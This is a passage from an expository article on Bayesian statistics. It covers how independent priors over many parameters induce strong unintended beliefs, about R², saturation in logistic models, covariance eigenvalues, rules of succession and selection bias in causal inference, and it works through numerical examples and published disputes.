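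Riha and colleagues also measured how the choice of prior affects predictive accuracy. They simulated 100 observations of an outcome that depended on 30 correlated predictors, which together explained half of its variance. With independent standard normal priors, predictions of new data got worse as the model included more predictors, even though the outcome depended on all of them. A prior that kept the distribution of R² stable avoided this decline. When the 30 predictors were uncorrelated and explained at least half of the variance, the two priors did about equally well, so an unrealistic belief about R² does not always make predictions noticeably worse.

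Polynomial regression can be worse because its predictors are powers of a single variable x and can be very large. With independent standard normal priors on the coefficients, the value of a degree-10 polynomial has a prior standard deviation of 1 at x = 0 and about 1,180 at x = 2.

### Saturation in logistic models

In the earlier logistic regression with 100 yes-or-no predictors, the prior put 65% of its mass on event probabilities below 0.01 or above 0.99. Raising the standard deviation of each coefficient from 1 to 2.5 increases this share to about 85%. With Cauchy priors of scale 2.5, it is about 99%.

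Analysts have good reasons to use independent heavy-tailed priors. *A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models* (2009) recommends independent t distributions as a remedy for separation, which happens when some combination of predictors perfectly divides the yes cases from the no cases. The usual estimates are then infinite, and a prior keeps them finite. This works for each coefficient, but it doesn't control the sum when there are many predictors.

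Saturation also implies that the predictors almost fully determine the outcome. If an event has probability θ, the variance that remains in its yes-or-no outcome is θ(1 − θ), which approaches 0 as θ approaches 0 or 1. Riha and colleagues prove that a version of R² for logistic models therefore tends to 1 as predictors are added. In the example with a standard deviation of 2.5, the prior implies that the predictors explain about 94% of the variance.

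Very wide priors in a logistic regression can also nearly rule out an effect of a predictor on the probability scale at any particular point, even when the analyst meant to allow for effects of any size. Lemoine simulated a logistic regression with one predictor and very wide normal priors on the intercept and slope, then computed how steeply the probability of the event changes with the predictor at a given point. The induced prior for this rate of change had a sharp spike at zero, because the probability is usually so close to 0 or 1 that it can barely change. Normal priors with a standard deviation of 2 gave a much more even distribution.

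For a model this small, a moderate amount of data removes most of the difference. *Logistic regression models* (2025) compares a vague normal prior with one chosen to make the event probability uniform, again with a single predictor. With 15 observations, the mean squared error was about ten times larger under the vague prior, and the average slope estimate was 0.61, compared with 0.28 under the other prior. With more data, the averages were 0.30 and 0.29. For models with many predictors, the remedy in *Bayesian Workflow* is either enough data or priors concentrated much more tightly around zero.

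### Inverse-Wishart priors on covariance matrices

A covariance matrix records the variances of k variables and the covariances between them. Its eigenvalues are the variances along k perpendicular directions, from the direction in which the data vary most to the one in which they vary least. If the variables are uncorrelated and have the same variance, all the eigenvalues are equal. The inverse-Wishart distribution is the most common subjective prior for such a matrix, according to Berger, partly because it makes the posterior easy to compute.

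Berger rewrites this prior in terms of the eigenvalues d₁ > d₂ > … > d_k. The density then contains the product of all the differences dᵢ − dⱼ, of which there are 45 for 10 variables and 4,950 for 100. This product is close to zero whenever any two eigenvalues are close, so the prior favors eigenvalues that are far apart. Berger considers this contrary to what most people would find reasonable.

The product of eigenvalue differences comes from the change of variables, so any smooth prior on the matrix entries contains it. With two variables, the eigenvalues are nearly equal only when the variances are nearly equal and the correlation is close to zero. Under an inverse-Wishart prior with three degrees of freedom and an identity scale matrix, the probability that the larger eigenvalue is within 10% of the smaller is about 0.2%. Without the factor d₁ − d₂, the same formula would give about 7%.

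In high dimensions, an inverse-Wishart prior makes the spread of a covariance matrix's eigenvalues nearly certain. With 100 variables, 200 degrees of freedom and an identity scale matrix, random-matrix theory implies that the largest eigenvalue of a matrix drawn from the prior is almost always around 30 times the smallest. The prior mean doesn't show this spread because its eigenvalues are all equal, which makes the prior appear to favour unrelated, equally variable quantities.

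### The dispute over four small examples

Kamary and Robert concluded that the posteriors in Seaman and colleagues' four examples are mostly stable, but their evidence is more mixed than that.

One example is a logistic regression of heart disease on age, with a normal prior of standard deviation 25 on both the intercept and the slope. At age 50, this prior puts 99.7% of its probability on risks below 0.01 or above 0.99. It also gives a 50% probability that the age at which the risk reaches one half is negative. Kamary and Robert object that nobody should use the same prior for both coefficients, since the slope is multiplied by ages of around 50. They also consider 25 arbitrary.

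They then compared several priors on a different dataset, in which the length of a Swiss banknote predicts whether it is counterfeit. The maximum likelihood estimates, which use no prior, are 233.3 for the intercept and −1.09 for the slope.

| Prior | Posterior mean of intercept | Posterior mean of slope |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 10 | 3.5 | −0.016 |
| Normal, standard deviation 25 | 19.0 | −0.088 |
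| Normal, standard deviation 100 | 137.6 | −0.640 |
| Normal, standard deviation 900 | 237.2 | −1.106 |
| g-prior | 237.6 | −1.106 |
| Flat | 236.4 | −1.100 |
| Jeffreys | 237.2 | −1.104 |

The g-prior is a normal prior whose covariance matrix adapts to the scale of the predictors. It gives similar results to the flat and Jeffreys priors, and Kamary and Robert emphasise this stability. But under the independent normal prior from the original example, with a standard deviation of 25, the slope is about twelve times too small. The intercept is the log-odds for a note of length zero, which is far from any real note, and a value of 233 is more than nine standard deviations from the mean of that prior. The table therefore supports both sides, since the independent normal prior had a large unintended effect and priors that adapt to the scale of the data avoided it.

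Another example is a set of regressions with similar coefficients, where a further parameter describes how much the coefficients differ between regressions. Seaman and colleagues found that a lognormal prior on this spread put too much probability near zero, and they proposed a wider gamma prior. Kamary and Robert simulated four regressions with 36 observations each and fitted both versions. The estimated slopes differed by at most 0.07 between the two priors, but the estimated spread of the slopes was about 0.4 under the lognormal prior and 2.3 under the gamma prior. Kamary and Robert find this natural, because four regressions provide little information about the spread. That is a fair defence if the slopes are the quantity of interest, but if an analyst wanted to know how much the regressions differ, her estimate would mostly reflect her prior.

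The example that Kamary and Robert dismiss most firmly is the proportion of a treatment's effect that a surrogate measurement captures, defined as one minus the ratio of two coefficients. With independent standard normal priors on the coefficients, only a quarter of the prior probability lies between 0 and 1, the range that makes sense for a proportion. They answer that an analyst who believes in this restriction should build it into the joint prior. Seaman and colleagues end up doing the same, so the two sides hardly disagree except about whether the example is worth discussing.

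The remaining example is a small case of the Dirichlet problem, using an evenness index (entropy divided by its maximum) for a table with eight outcomes. Under the uniform prior, the index has mean 0.83 and standard deviation 0.08. Seaman and colleagues preferred β = 0.25, which gives a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.16. Kamary and Robert simulated data and compared values of β from 0.1 to 1. With 50 observations, the posterior means ranged from 0.31 to 0.45, and with 10,000 they all lay between 0.395 and 0.397. Some of the spread at small sample sizes may be simulation noise, since the estimates at 100 observations do not rise steadily with β. Kamary and Robert also label β = 1/8 as the Jeffreys prior, but Jeffreys' rule gives 1/2, the value in Berger's example.

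The models in this exchange are too small to show much about what happens when many priors combine. The failure in the logistic example comes from the predictor's scale, which Kamary and Robert's alternatives correct for. Those alternatives are not always available in large models. If there are more predictors than observations, the g-prior requires inverting a matrix that has no inverse, and a flat prior leaves some combinations of coefficients with a flat, improper posterior.

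In the evenness example, the uniform prior gives the index a standard deviation of 0.08 with eight outcomes and 0.0025 with 1,000, about thirty times smaller. Kamary and Robert's smallest dataset had about six observations per outcome. At the same ratio, a table of 1,000 outcomes would have 6,250 observations. When Nemenman and colleagues tested tables of that size, the priors with a fixed β were still far off at 100 observations, or one for every ten outcomes.

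## When do data correct the belief, and when do they not?

In the evenness example with eight outcomes, values of β from 0.1 to 1 gave almost the same answer after 10,000 observations. Data often overwhelm a prior in this way, and a classical theorem gives conditions under which they must. One condition, which many large models do not satisfy, is that the number of parameters stays fixed as the data grow.

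### A fixed number of parameters

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem applies to a model with a fixed number of parameters and a growing number n of independent observations. It assumes that the model is correct, that the true parameter values lie strictly inside the allowed range, and that the distribution of the data changes smoothly with the parameters. Different parameter values must produce distinguishable data, and the Fisher information must be positive in every direction. The prior density must be continuous and positive around the true values.

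Under these conditions, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum likelihood estimate, with covariance equal to the inverse of the Fisher information in the n observations. This limit does not depend on the prior. The prior typically shifts the centre of the posterior by an amount of order 1/n, while the width of the posterior is of order 1/√n, so as n grows, the prior's effect becomes small even compared with the remaining uncertainty.

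A very wide prior on a single mean barely affects the estimate, even with only one measurement. Suppose the prior is normal with mean 0 and variance 1,000, and the measurement has an error variance of 1. The posterior mean is 1,000/1,001 of the measurement, so a measurement of 5 gives an estimate of 4.995, with a standard deviation just under 1.

The theorem does not establish how large n must be, and with many parameters it may have to be enormous. Suppose each of the engineer's 1,000 parts fails 5% of the time, and she tests each part 20 times. With independent uniform priors, her estimate for a part that failed once is 9%, as before. The parts average about one failure each, so her posterior mean for the average failure rate is about 9.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. The true average is more than 20 standard deviations below that. Dividing the total number of failures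 by the 20,000 tests would have given an estimate of about 5%, with a standard error of 0.15 percentage points.

The uniform prior's two imaginary observations raise the estimate for a typical part by about four points, which is less than the six points of uncertainty about that part. But the errors are all in the same direction, so averaging over many parts shrinks the uncertainty but not the error. More tests on the same parts would eventually correct the average, as the theorem implies. She would need about 17,000 tests per part before the error in the average shrank to one posterior standard deviation of that average, and this number grows in proportion to the number of parts.

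Gelman and colleagues doubt that the theorem offers much reassurance in modern applications. When data are plentiful, analysts can and should ask finer questions, which require more parameters, so the prior rarely becomes irrelevant. The theorem also does not cover models with infinitely many parameters, where the posterior can stay wrong no matter how much data there is.

### Independence between cases

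An analyst who knows nothing about a long series of cases might give every possible sequence of successes and failures the same probability. If the first 900 cases are all successes, only two sequences of 901 cases remain possible, one ending in a success and one in a failure, and they are equally probable. The chance of success in the next case is therefore still one half.

Laplace instead put a uniform prior on the long-run rate of success. After n successes in a row, the probability that the next case is also a success is then (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 901/902 when n = 900. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) describes this rule as the oldest Bayesian account of such inferences after Bayes's own.

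In *On Inductive Logic* (1945), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap compared these two ways of spreading probability. A state-description specifies which individuals have a property, and a structure-description specifies only how many have it. Carnap's function c_w gives every state-description the same probability. His preferred function, c\*, gives every structure-description the same probability and divides it equally among the state-descriptions with that count. For 101 individuals, c\* gives each count from 0 to 101 a probability of 1/102, while c_w makes a count near 50 far more probable than a count near 0 or 101, because many more state-descriptions produce it.

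Carnap thought that c_w looked no less plausible than c\* at first glance. He rejected it because using it would amount to a rule "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations for the future". He argued that c\* could be justified only by its consequences, not by the principle of indifference.

George Boole had published the same result in 1854, for balls drawn from a bag. If every way of colouring an unlimited number of balls black or white is equally probable, drawing a run of white balls does not change the probability that the next ball is white. Boole took this as evidence that probability theory cannot be used to decide which cases to treat as equally likely.

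According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction*, John Maynard Keynes objected in 1921 that Laplace's rule treats the probability of an event as unknown, with all values equally likely, yet gives the event a probability of exactly one half before any observations. These two claims are consistent, since one half is the average of a uniform distribution. But the objection does show that ignorance about a single case cannot settle which prior to use. Both of Carnap's functions give the first case a probability of one half, and they differ only in how they relate one case to another.

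*The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) explains a theorem by Bruno de Finetti, which says that if the order of the cases carries no information and the series can continue without end, any assignment of probabilities is equivalent to a prior on the long-run rate of success. That prior is uniform for c\*, while for c_w it puts all its probability on a rate of exactly one half. An analyst who treats all sequences as equally likely has therefore assumed that she knows the rate, so no data can change her belief about it.

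There are many priors between these extremes. The philosopher W. E. Johnson derived a family of rules for two outcomes in which, after s successes in n cases, the probability that the next case is a success is (s + k)/(n + 2k). This is the Dirichlet formula with k in place of β. With k = 1 it is Laplace's rule, and as k grows it approaches c_w. With k = 1,000, 900 straight successes raise the probability of another only to 1,900/2,900, or about 66%.

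The engineer's independent priors are more flexible than c_w, because she can learn about any part by testing it, though not by testing other parts. Even if 900 parts never failed, however many times she tested them, her prior for the 901st would still be uniform, with an average failure rate of one half. In problems with missing data, the same independence between parameters can hide a selection bias.

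Laplace's prior does allow learning from one case to the next, but it also contains a strong belief. Zabell points out that it assigns a probability of only 1/(N + 1) to all N cases in a population being successes. After 900 successes in a population of 10,000, the probability that the other 9,100 are also successes is 901/10,001, or 9%. Laplace applied his rule to 1,826,213 recorded sunrises. By Zabell's calculation, that record implies only a 56% chance that the sun will rise every day for the next 4,000 years.

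Data can support a rule with no exceptions only if the prior gives that rule some probability. In 1919 Harold Jeffreys and Dorothy Wrinch proposed giving some prior probability to rates of exactly 0 and 1. If an analyst puts 10% on a rate of exactly 1 and spreads the rest evenly over the rates between 0 and 1, 900 straight successes raise that 10% to 99%.

### A new parameter with every observation

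In other models, each new observation or group of observations brings its own parameter, so the number of parameters never becomes small relative to the data. Charles Stein gave an example in 1959. Suppose an analyst measures each of 100 unknown means once, with an error variance of 1, and gives the means flat, independent priors. The posterior for each mean is then normal, centred on its measurement, with variance 1, which is sensible for any single mean.

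Now suppose she wants the sum of the squared means, and that its true value is 100. Each measurement error adds 1 to the expected square of the measurement, so the sum of squares she observes will typically be about 200. In the posterior, each mean has variance 1 around its measurement, which adds another 100. Her posterior therefore has

mean = 200 + 100 = 300

variance = 2 × 100 + 4 × 200 = 1,000,

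so its standard deviation is about 32. The true value lies more than six standard deviations below the centre. The measurements had already inflated the sum by 100, and the analyst should have subtracted that amount instead of adding it again.

More data of the same kind make this worse. Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2015), in *Overall Objective Priors*, consider the average squared mean, whose true value is 1 in this example. As the number of means grows, the posterior concentrates ever more sharply around the true value plus 2. With 10,000 means, the posterior estimate would be 3, give or take 0.03.

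Replacing the flat priors with normal priors of variance 1,000 lowers the posterior mean for the sum only from 300 to 299.5. Berger and his co-authors argue that vague priors of this kind are more dangerous than flat ones. When a flat prior gives an improper posterior, the computation usually fails to converge, which alerts the analyst. In the same problem, a vague prior gives a proper posterior that depends on how vague she happened to make the prior, and she may not notice.

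The 100 measurements do contain the information she needs. If she gives the means a common unknown variance, a sum of squares of 200 implies that this variance is about 1, and the posterior for the sum of squared means centres near 100. Flat priors also give poor estimates of the individual means taken together. With three or more means, an estimator by James and Stein that pulls the measurements towards zero always has a lower expected total squared error than the measurements themselves. In this example it would roughly halve that error. Berger recalls that no estimator always improves on the measurements when there are only one or two means.

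The Neyman–Scott problem shows a similar failure for a single parameter that appears in every observation. Suppose a laboratory wants to know the error variance σ² of an instrument and measures each of m blood samples twice. The true level of each sample is a *nuisance parameter*, an unknown that the model needs but the laboratory does not want to estimate. For each sample, the squared deviations of the two readings from the true level add up to 2σ² on average, but their squared deviations from their own average add up to only σ². The maximum likelihood estimate adds up the second kind of deviation over all samples and divides by the number of readings, 2m, so it converges to σ²/2 as m grows.

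Berger points out that the Jeffreys-rule prior, which is flat in the sample levels and proportional to 1/σ^(m+2), leads to the same wrong value. Each new sample multiplies the prior by another 1/σ, so the pull towards small variances grows at the same rate as the evidence. With 1,000 samples and a true variance of 4, the posterior centres on 2 with a standard deviation of about 0.06. A prior proportional to 1/σ², whatever the number of samples, would centre the posterior on about 4. The flat priors on the sample levels are therefore harmless here, whereas flat priors on the means caused the whole error in Stein's example.

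### Data that fix only a combination

The remaining problem can arise with just two parameters. Suppose a machine fails exactly when it has a flawed part and there is a power surge, and that these happen independently with probabilities a and b. Records of failures can determine the product ab, but not a or b separately. If the failure rate is 5%, then a = 0.1 with b = 0.5 fits as well as a = 0.5 with b = 0.1. All such pairs lie on a curve of constant likelihood, which statisticians call a ridge.

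The data determine which ridge is correct, but the probabilities along it come from the prior. With independent uniform priors on a and b, the density of a on this ridge is proportional to 1/a between 0.05 and 1. The posterior therefore gives a 23% probability that more than half of the parts are flawed, even with unlimited failure records. The Fisher information is zero along the ridge, which violates a condition of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem.

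Gelman and colleagues discuss a more realistic case, the Gaussian process, a standard model for quantities that vary over space or time. In their version, the values at two points a distance h apart have covariance σ² exp(−κh), where σ² is the overall variance and a small κ means long-range correlation. Over a short distance, the squared difference between two values averages about 2σ²κh. Many closely spaced readings on a fixed interval therefore determine the product σ²κ (which the paper prints as σ²√κ) but provide only limited information about σ² and κ separately. For example, a variance of 1 with κ = 2 produces much the same local variation as a variance of 10 with κ = 0.2.

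The prior on κ then affects the estimate of σ², even if the analyst chose the two priors separately. For example, if the prior on κ makes short ranges very unlikely, the posterior nearly rules out small variances. Fixing κ in advance would remove the ambiguity, but there is evidence the model fits better when κ can vary. Gelman and colleagues favour priors that treat movement along the ridge separately from movement across it. They know of no general method for finding such ridges in more complex models.

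Models with many parameters often have directions in parameter space along which even large changes have little effect on the data. *Far from Asymptopia* (Abbott and Machta, 2023) studies how these irrelevant directions affect the Jeffreys prior. Its main example resembles a radioactive source with several components, each decaying at an unknown rate. Abbott and Machta simulated 26 noisy measurements of the total and analysed them with models that had between 1 and 26 decay rates.

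The posterior from the Jeffreys prior fitted the data reasonably well with three decay rates, but with 26 its predictions were more than 20 standard deviations from the best fit. On average, an analyst with this prior would have learned less than one bit from the experiment, which is less information than the answer to a fair yes-or-no question.

The Jeffreys prior weights each region of parameter space by its volume, with distances measured using Fisher information. If a direction is too short for the data to distinguish its two ends, it should not influence the result, but its length still multiplies the volume. With 23 such directions, small differences in their lengths multiply into enormous differences in weight, so the prior concentrates where the product of those lengths is largest.

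Abbott and Machta illustrate this with a cone. One parameter, θ, runs along its axis from 0 to 50 and measurably affects the data. Another 25 parameters describe its cross-section, which widens in proportion to θ but is always too narrow to measure. The Jeffreys prior for θ is then proportional to θ²⁵. If a measurement gives θ = 10 with a standard error of 1, the posterior centres on about 12, even though the data reveal nothing about the other 25 parameters.

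Repeating an experiment M times lengthens every direction by a factor of √M, so enough repetitions would make all the parameters measurable. But in real scientific models, some directions are commonly 10⁻¹⁰ times as important as the leading one, so measuring them equally well would take 10²⁰ repetitions. The amount of data required grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

An independent lognormal prior on the decay rates did better than the Jeffreys prior in high dimensions, but it also got worse as parameters were added. Abbott and Machta recommend the prior that maximises the expected information from the experiment, and its performance did not decline. But this prior depends on how much data the analyst plans to collect, so it is hard to interpret as a belief held before the experiment. It is also difficult to compute for large models.

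### Comparing the prior with the data

An analyst can check whether her data are likely to correct an induced prior on a quantity by comparing the prior's standard deviation, v, with the standard error, s, of an estimate of that quantity from the data alone. If the prior and the likelihood are both roughly normal, the posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the data estimate, and the prior's weight is s²/(s² + v²).

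Gelman and colleagues give an example in which the sample looks large but s is much greater than v. A survey of about 3,000 people found that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have daughters, with a standard error of 3.3 points. Known differences in the sex ratio between groups are mostly half a point or less, which suggests a prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. The prior gets 98% of the weight, and the posterior mean is 0.2 points, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The same survey would be large enough to study a real difference of 5 points.

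A small s does not guarantee that the data will win, because the induced prior may be centred very far from the truth. For the engineer's 1,000 parts, s is 0.15 percentage points and v is 0.9, but the data point to a value about 49 prior standard deviations from the centre. What matters is how steeply the induced prior rises or falls near the value that the data suggest. For small shifts, the prior moves the estimate by approximately

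s² × slope of the logarithm of the induced density at the data's estimate.

The data have corrected the belief if the predicted shift is much smaller than the standard error s. In Stein's example, flat priors on 100 means imply a density for the sum of their squares, S, that is proportional to S⁴⁹. At S = 100, the slope of the log density is 0.49 and s is about 24, so the predicted shift is 0.49 × 24, or about 12, standard errors. The flat priors on the means therefore imply a very steep prior on S, even though that prior has no finite width to compare with s.

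The next table applies the formula to four of the examples above.

| Quantity | Data alone | Posterior | Predicted shift (standard errors) | Actual shift (standard errors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mean, prior variance 1,000 | 5 ± 1 | 4.995 ± 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Average failure rate of 1,000 parts | 5% ± 0.15 | 9.1% ± 0.19 | 31 | 27 |
| Sum of 100 squared means | 100 ± 24 | 300 ± 32 | 12 | 8 |
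| Instrument variance, 1,000 pairs | 4 ± 0.18 | 2 ± 0.06 | 22 | 11 |

The formula overstates the large shifts, but it clearly separates the harmless prior from the other three. It requires an estimate of the quantity made without the prior, and sometimes none exists. For example, the engineer cannot estimate the fraction of flawed parts from failure records alone, so s is infinite for that fraction. The engineer would have to inspect some parts.

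## How can independent priors rule out selection bias?

Inspecting some parts helps the engineer only if those parts are typical of the rest, or if she can correct for how she picked them. An analyst has the same problem when she sees outcomes for only some people, and the traits that affect the outcome also affect who is observed. *Selection bias* is the difference between the average among the observed cases and the average in the whole population. To deal with it, the analyst can build one model of how traits affect the outcome and another of how they affect selection. If there are many traits and she gives the two models independent priors, she may have ruled out any sizeable selection bias before seeing the data.

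### A lottery with known odds

James Robins and Ya'acov Ritov published the best-known example in 1997. In one version, a health agency wants to know what share of a population has antibodies to a virus. It has detailed records on everyone, but the test is expensive, so it draws a random sample and uses a lottery to decide whether to test each person in it, with odds that depend on the person's records. Let g(x) be the chance that a sampled person with traits x gets tested, and b(x) the chance that such a person has antibodies. The agency knows g exactly because it chose g. Among people with the same traits, the lottery's outcome is unrelated to whether they have antibodies.

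A tested person with antibodies contributes g(x)b(x) to the likelihood, a tested person without them contributes g(x)(1 − b(x)), and an untested person contributes 1 − g(x). Because g is known, the factors g(x) and 1 − g(x) are constants, and they cancel when Bayes' theorem rescales the posterior. Ritov and colleagues point out that if the prior on b does not depend on g, the posterior does not either, and the untested people have no effect on the result.

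The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, a standard tool of survey sampling, uses g instead. It counts each positive test as 1/g(x) people and divides the total by the sample size, including untested people. A person with traits x has a positive test with probability g(x)b(x), so the expected count for that person is b(x), and the estimate is right on average for any b.

Suppose the sample has 500 young people, of whom 10% have antibodies, and 500 old people, of whom 50% do. The agency tests a tenth of the young and half of the old. It finds 5 positives among 50 young people and 125 among 250 old people, so 43% of the tests are positive, although the true share is 30%. The estimator counts each young positive as 10 people and each old positive as 2, which gives 300 out of 1,000.

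A Bayesian analyst would also do well here by estimating the two groups separately and averaging them. This becomes difficult when the records are so detailed that hardly any two people are alike. *Robins and Wasserman Respond to a Nobel Prize Winner* (Robins and Wasserman, 2012) gives an example with 100,000 traits and 1,000 people, where most combinations of traits have no observations. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator still works. If everyone has at least a 1/4 chance of being tested, Hoeffding's inequality implies that an estimate from a sample of 1,000 will be within 17 percentage points of the truth at least 95% of the time, however many traits there are.

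### The same data from two different populations

Ritov and colleagues show that ignoring g can make the answer impossible to find, even with a single trait. In one example, the trait runs from 0 to 1, and that range is divided into m short intervals. The chance of a test is 3/4 in one half of each interval and 1/4 in the other, and which half has the higher chance varies irregularly between intervals. The example compares two populations. In the first, each person has antibodies with probability 5/8. In the second, each person's probability of having antibodies equals their chance of a test, so the overall share is 1/2.

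If we don't know which half of an interval has the higher chance of a test, a person from that interval gets a test with probability 1/2 in both populations. The probability of a positive test is 5/16 in both, calculated as 1/2 × 5/8 in the first and as the average of (3/4)² and (1/4)² in the second. An analyst who does not know g therefore cannot distinguish the populations unless some interval contains more than one person. Ritov and colleagues require only that m grow faster than the sample size n, but m must be well above n² to make shared intervals unlikely. With 1,000 people and 50 million intervals, the chance of any shared interval is about 1%.

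An analyst who knows g can tell the populations apart with 1,000 people, because the two shares differ by 0.125 and the Horvitz–Thompson estimate has a standard error of about 0.04 in the first population and 0.03 in the second. But a Bayesian analyst whose prior on b ignores g reaches the same posterior whether or not she knows g, so she must be wrong about at least one of the populations. If her prior gives everyone a common unknown rate, she estimates 5/8 for both, because 5/8 of the tests are positive in each. If she gives each half-interval its own independent uniform prior, she estimates 1/2 for both, because a few hundred tests hardly affect the average of 100 million rates.

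Robins and Ritov proved more generally that no estimator that ignores g can be uniformly consistent. At every sample size, any such estimator is likely to be far off for some populations. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) explains how this conflicts with the likelihood principle, the rule that all the evidence in the data lies in the likelihood function. Anyone who follows that rule must give the same answer whatever g is, so they cannot have the guarantee that the Horvitz–Thompson estimator provides.

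Robins and Wasserman acknowledge that this estimator has weaknesses. Its estimates can exceed 100%, and it uses nothing from the records except each person's chance of being tested. It can also be very imprecise, because someone who had a 1% chance of being tested and tests positive counts as 100 people. Improved versions fix these problems and keep the guarantee.

### Why the prior expects no bias

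The example shows that a prior that ignores selection can fail. In 2021, the statistician Antonio Linero offered an explanation of what such a prior assumes. He argued that independent priors on the outcome and selection models are often *dogmatic* about selection bias, meaning they concentrate so tightly on one value of the bias that realistic data cannot overcome them. DiTraglia and Liu (2024), in *Bayesian Double Machine Learning for Causal Inference*, apply this argument to treatment effects, where selection bias is the amount by which a simple comparison of treated and untreated people differs from the true effect.

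Their model has two equations:

D = γ₁X₁ + … + γ_P X_P + V

Y = αD + β₁X₁ + … + β_P X_P + ε

D is the treatment, such as the dose of a drug, Y is the outcome, and the X's are P covariates, the traits the analyst adjusts for. The effect of interest is α. The γ's describe selection, the β's describe how the covariates affect the outcome, and V and ε are independent noise terms. If the covariates are uncorrelated and have variance 1, and V also has variance 1, then

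selection bias = (γ₁β₁ + … + γ_Pβ_P) / (1 + γ₁² + … + γ_P²).

The numerator is the inner product of the two coefficient vectors. It is large only if the covariates that raise the dose mostly raise the outcome or mostly lower it.

If all the γ's and β's have independent normal priors with mean 0 and variance 1/P, as in a ridge regression, the covariates contribute a variance of about 1 to the treatment and about 1 to the outcome, not counting the treatment's effect. Each product γⱼβⱼ has mean 0 and variance 1/P², so the sum of P products has variance 1/P. The denominator is close to 2, so the induced prior on the selection bias is approximately normal with mean 0 and variance 1/(4P). For other prior widths, the variance is c/P, where c depends on those widths and on the noise in the treatment.

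With 100 covariates, this prior has a standard deviation of 0.05. If the two vectors had their typical lengths but pointed in the same direction, the bias would be 0.5, ten standard deviations from the centre. With 1,000 covariates, the standard deviation is 0.016. The prior is this narrow because the selection and outcome vectors, like the random vectors described earlier, are almost always nearly perpendicular.

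The effect persists under wider priors. If each coefficient has variance 1 instead of 1/P, the inner product has a standard deviation of √P, but the denominator grows to about P, so the standard deviation of the bias is about 1/√P. With 100 covariates, the bias has a standard deviation of about 0.1, even though the covariates now contribute a standard deviation of 10 to the outcome.

DiTraglia and Liu remark that an analyst who really believed there was no selection bias would have no reason to adjust for the covariates.

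### What this does to an estimate

The induced prior affects the estimate through shrinkage. A normal prior centred on zero pulls the β's towards zero, so the fitted model attributes too little of the outcome to the covariates. Because the treatment is correlated with the covariates, the estimate of α picks up some of their remaining influence. Hahn and colleagues named this *regularisation-induced confounding*. The analyst cannot prevent it by describing selection more carefully in a separate prior. The likelihood splits into one factor for the outcome and one for the treatment, so with independent priors nothing she assumes or learns about the γ's affects her estimate of α.

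DiTraglia and Liu show that if the prior keeps the total contribution of the P covariates stable as P grows, the bias in the estimate is of order P/n, where n is the number of observations. The uncertainty is of order 1/√n, so the bias is negligible only if P is much smaller than √n. With 10,000 observations, that means far fewer than 100 covariates.

Linero's theorem on the bias of ridge regression covers the harder case where P grows in proportion to n. The bias then converges to a nonzero value, so collecting more observations and covariates in the same proportion does not remove it. A simulation design by DiTraglia and Liu illustrates the size of this bias. It has 200 observations and 100 covariates, every γ is 0.1, the β's are drawn around −0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and both noise terms have variance 1. Regressing the outcome on the treatment alone would give a bias of about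 −0.25. Standard results on large random matrices imply that ridge regression, with a prior as wide as the actual spread of the β's, would still have a bias of about −0.13. Adjusting for all 100 covariates would therefore remove only about half of the selection bias, and the same would be true with 20,000 observations and 10,000 covariates. With 2,000 observations and the original 100 covariates, the bias would shrink to about −0.02, roughly one standard error.

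### Trees, sparse models and pretrained networks

The same thing happens in models without coefficient vectors. Linero simulated priors based on ensembles of decision trees, which add up many small trees that each split the data on a few covariates. The induced prior on the selection bias narrowed as the number of covariates grew from 1 to 10 to 50.

Suppose we draw one ensemble of trees for selection and another for the outcome, each scaled to have an average variance of 1 across people. Every tree makes a single split, at a random point on a randomly chosen covariate, and the covariates are independent and uniform. The covariance between the two ensembles has a standard deviation of 0.63 with 1 covariate, 0.20 with 10 and 0.09 with 50. When there is only one covariate, both ensembles have to use it, so they often rise and fall together, but with 50, the positive and negative contributions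 from different covariates mostly cancel out.

Sparse priors, which assume that only a few covariates matter, can be even more extreme. If selection depends on 5 of 100 uncorrelated covariates and the outcome depends on another 5, chosen independently, the two sets have a 77% chance of not overlapping, in which case the selection bias is exactly zero.

Melnychuk, Balazadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, tested whether the priors of prior-data fitted networks also imply that selection bias is close to zero. Developers train these neural networks on many synthetic datasets so that they approximate Bayesian inference on a new dataset in a single pass. The prior is the process that generated the synthetic data. For three such networks (TabPFN, CausalPFN and CausalFM), Melnychuk and colleagues drew 512 datasets of 10,000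 cases from the training process and computed the selection bias in each. The values clustered tightly around zero. Adding covariates did not tighten the clustering much, whereas it did under the Gaussian process priors used for comparison. The concentration near zero therefore seems to come mainly from how developers generate the data and not from dimension alone.

### Linking the two models

One remedy is to add the selection model's prediction to the outcome model as a covariate. In Linero's version, the analyst regresses the treatment on the covariates, then adds the predicted treatment to the outcome regression with its own coefficient κ. This in effect replaces each βⱼ with κγⱼ plus an independent remainder. In the running example, the selection bias is then about κ/2, regardless of the number of covariates. If κ has a standard normal prior, the bias has a prior standard deviation of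 about 0.5, compared with 0.05 for 100 covariates without the remedy.

Robins and Wasserman describe an improved Horvitz–Thompson estimator that uses a related term. It fits a logistic regression for the outcome among the tested people, with 1/g(x) as a predictor. So this frequentist estimator, like the Bayesian remedy, lets the outcome vary systematically with the chance of selection.

DiTraglia and Liu take a different route. They substitute the treatment equation into the outcome equation, which gives

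Y = δ₁X₁ + … + δ_P X_P + U, where δⱼ = αγⱼ + βⱼ and U = ε + αV.

This is a *reduced-form* equation, since it predicts the outcome from the covariates alone. The covariance between U and V is α times the variance of V, so dividing the covariance by that variance gives the treatment effect, α. The analyst places independent priors on the δ's and the γ's and a separate prior on the covariance matrix of U and V, computes the posterior, and converts each draw of the matrix into a value of α. The method is called Bayesian double machine learning, after a frequentist method that also residualises both the outcome and the treatment.

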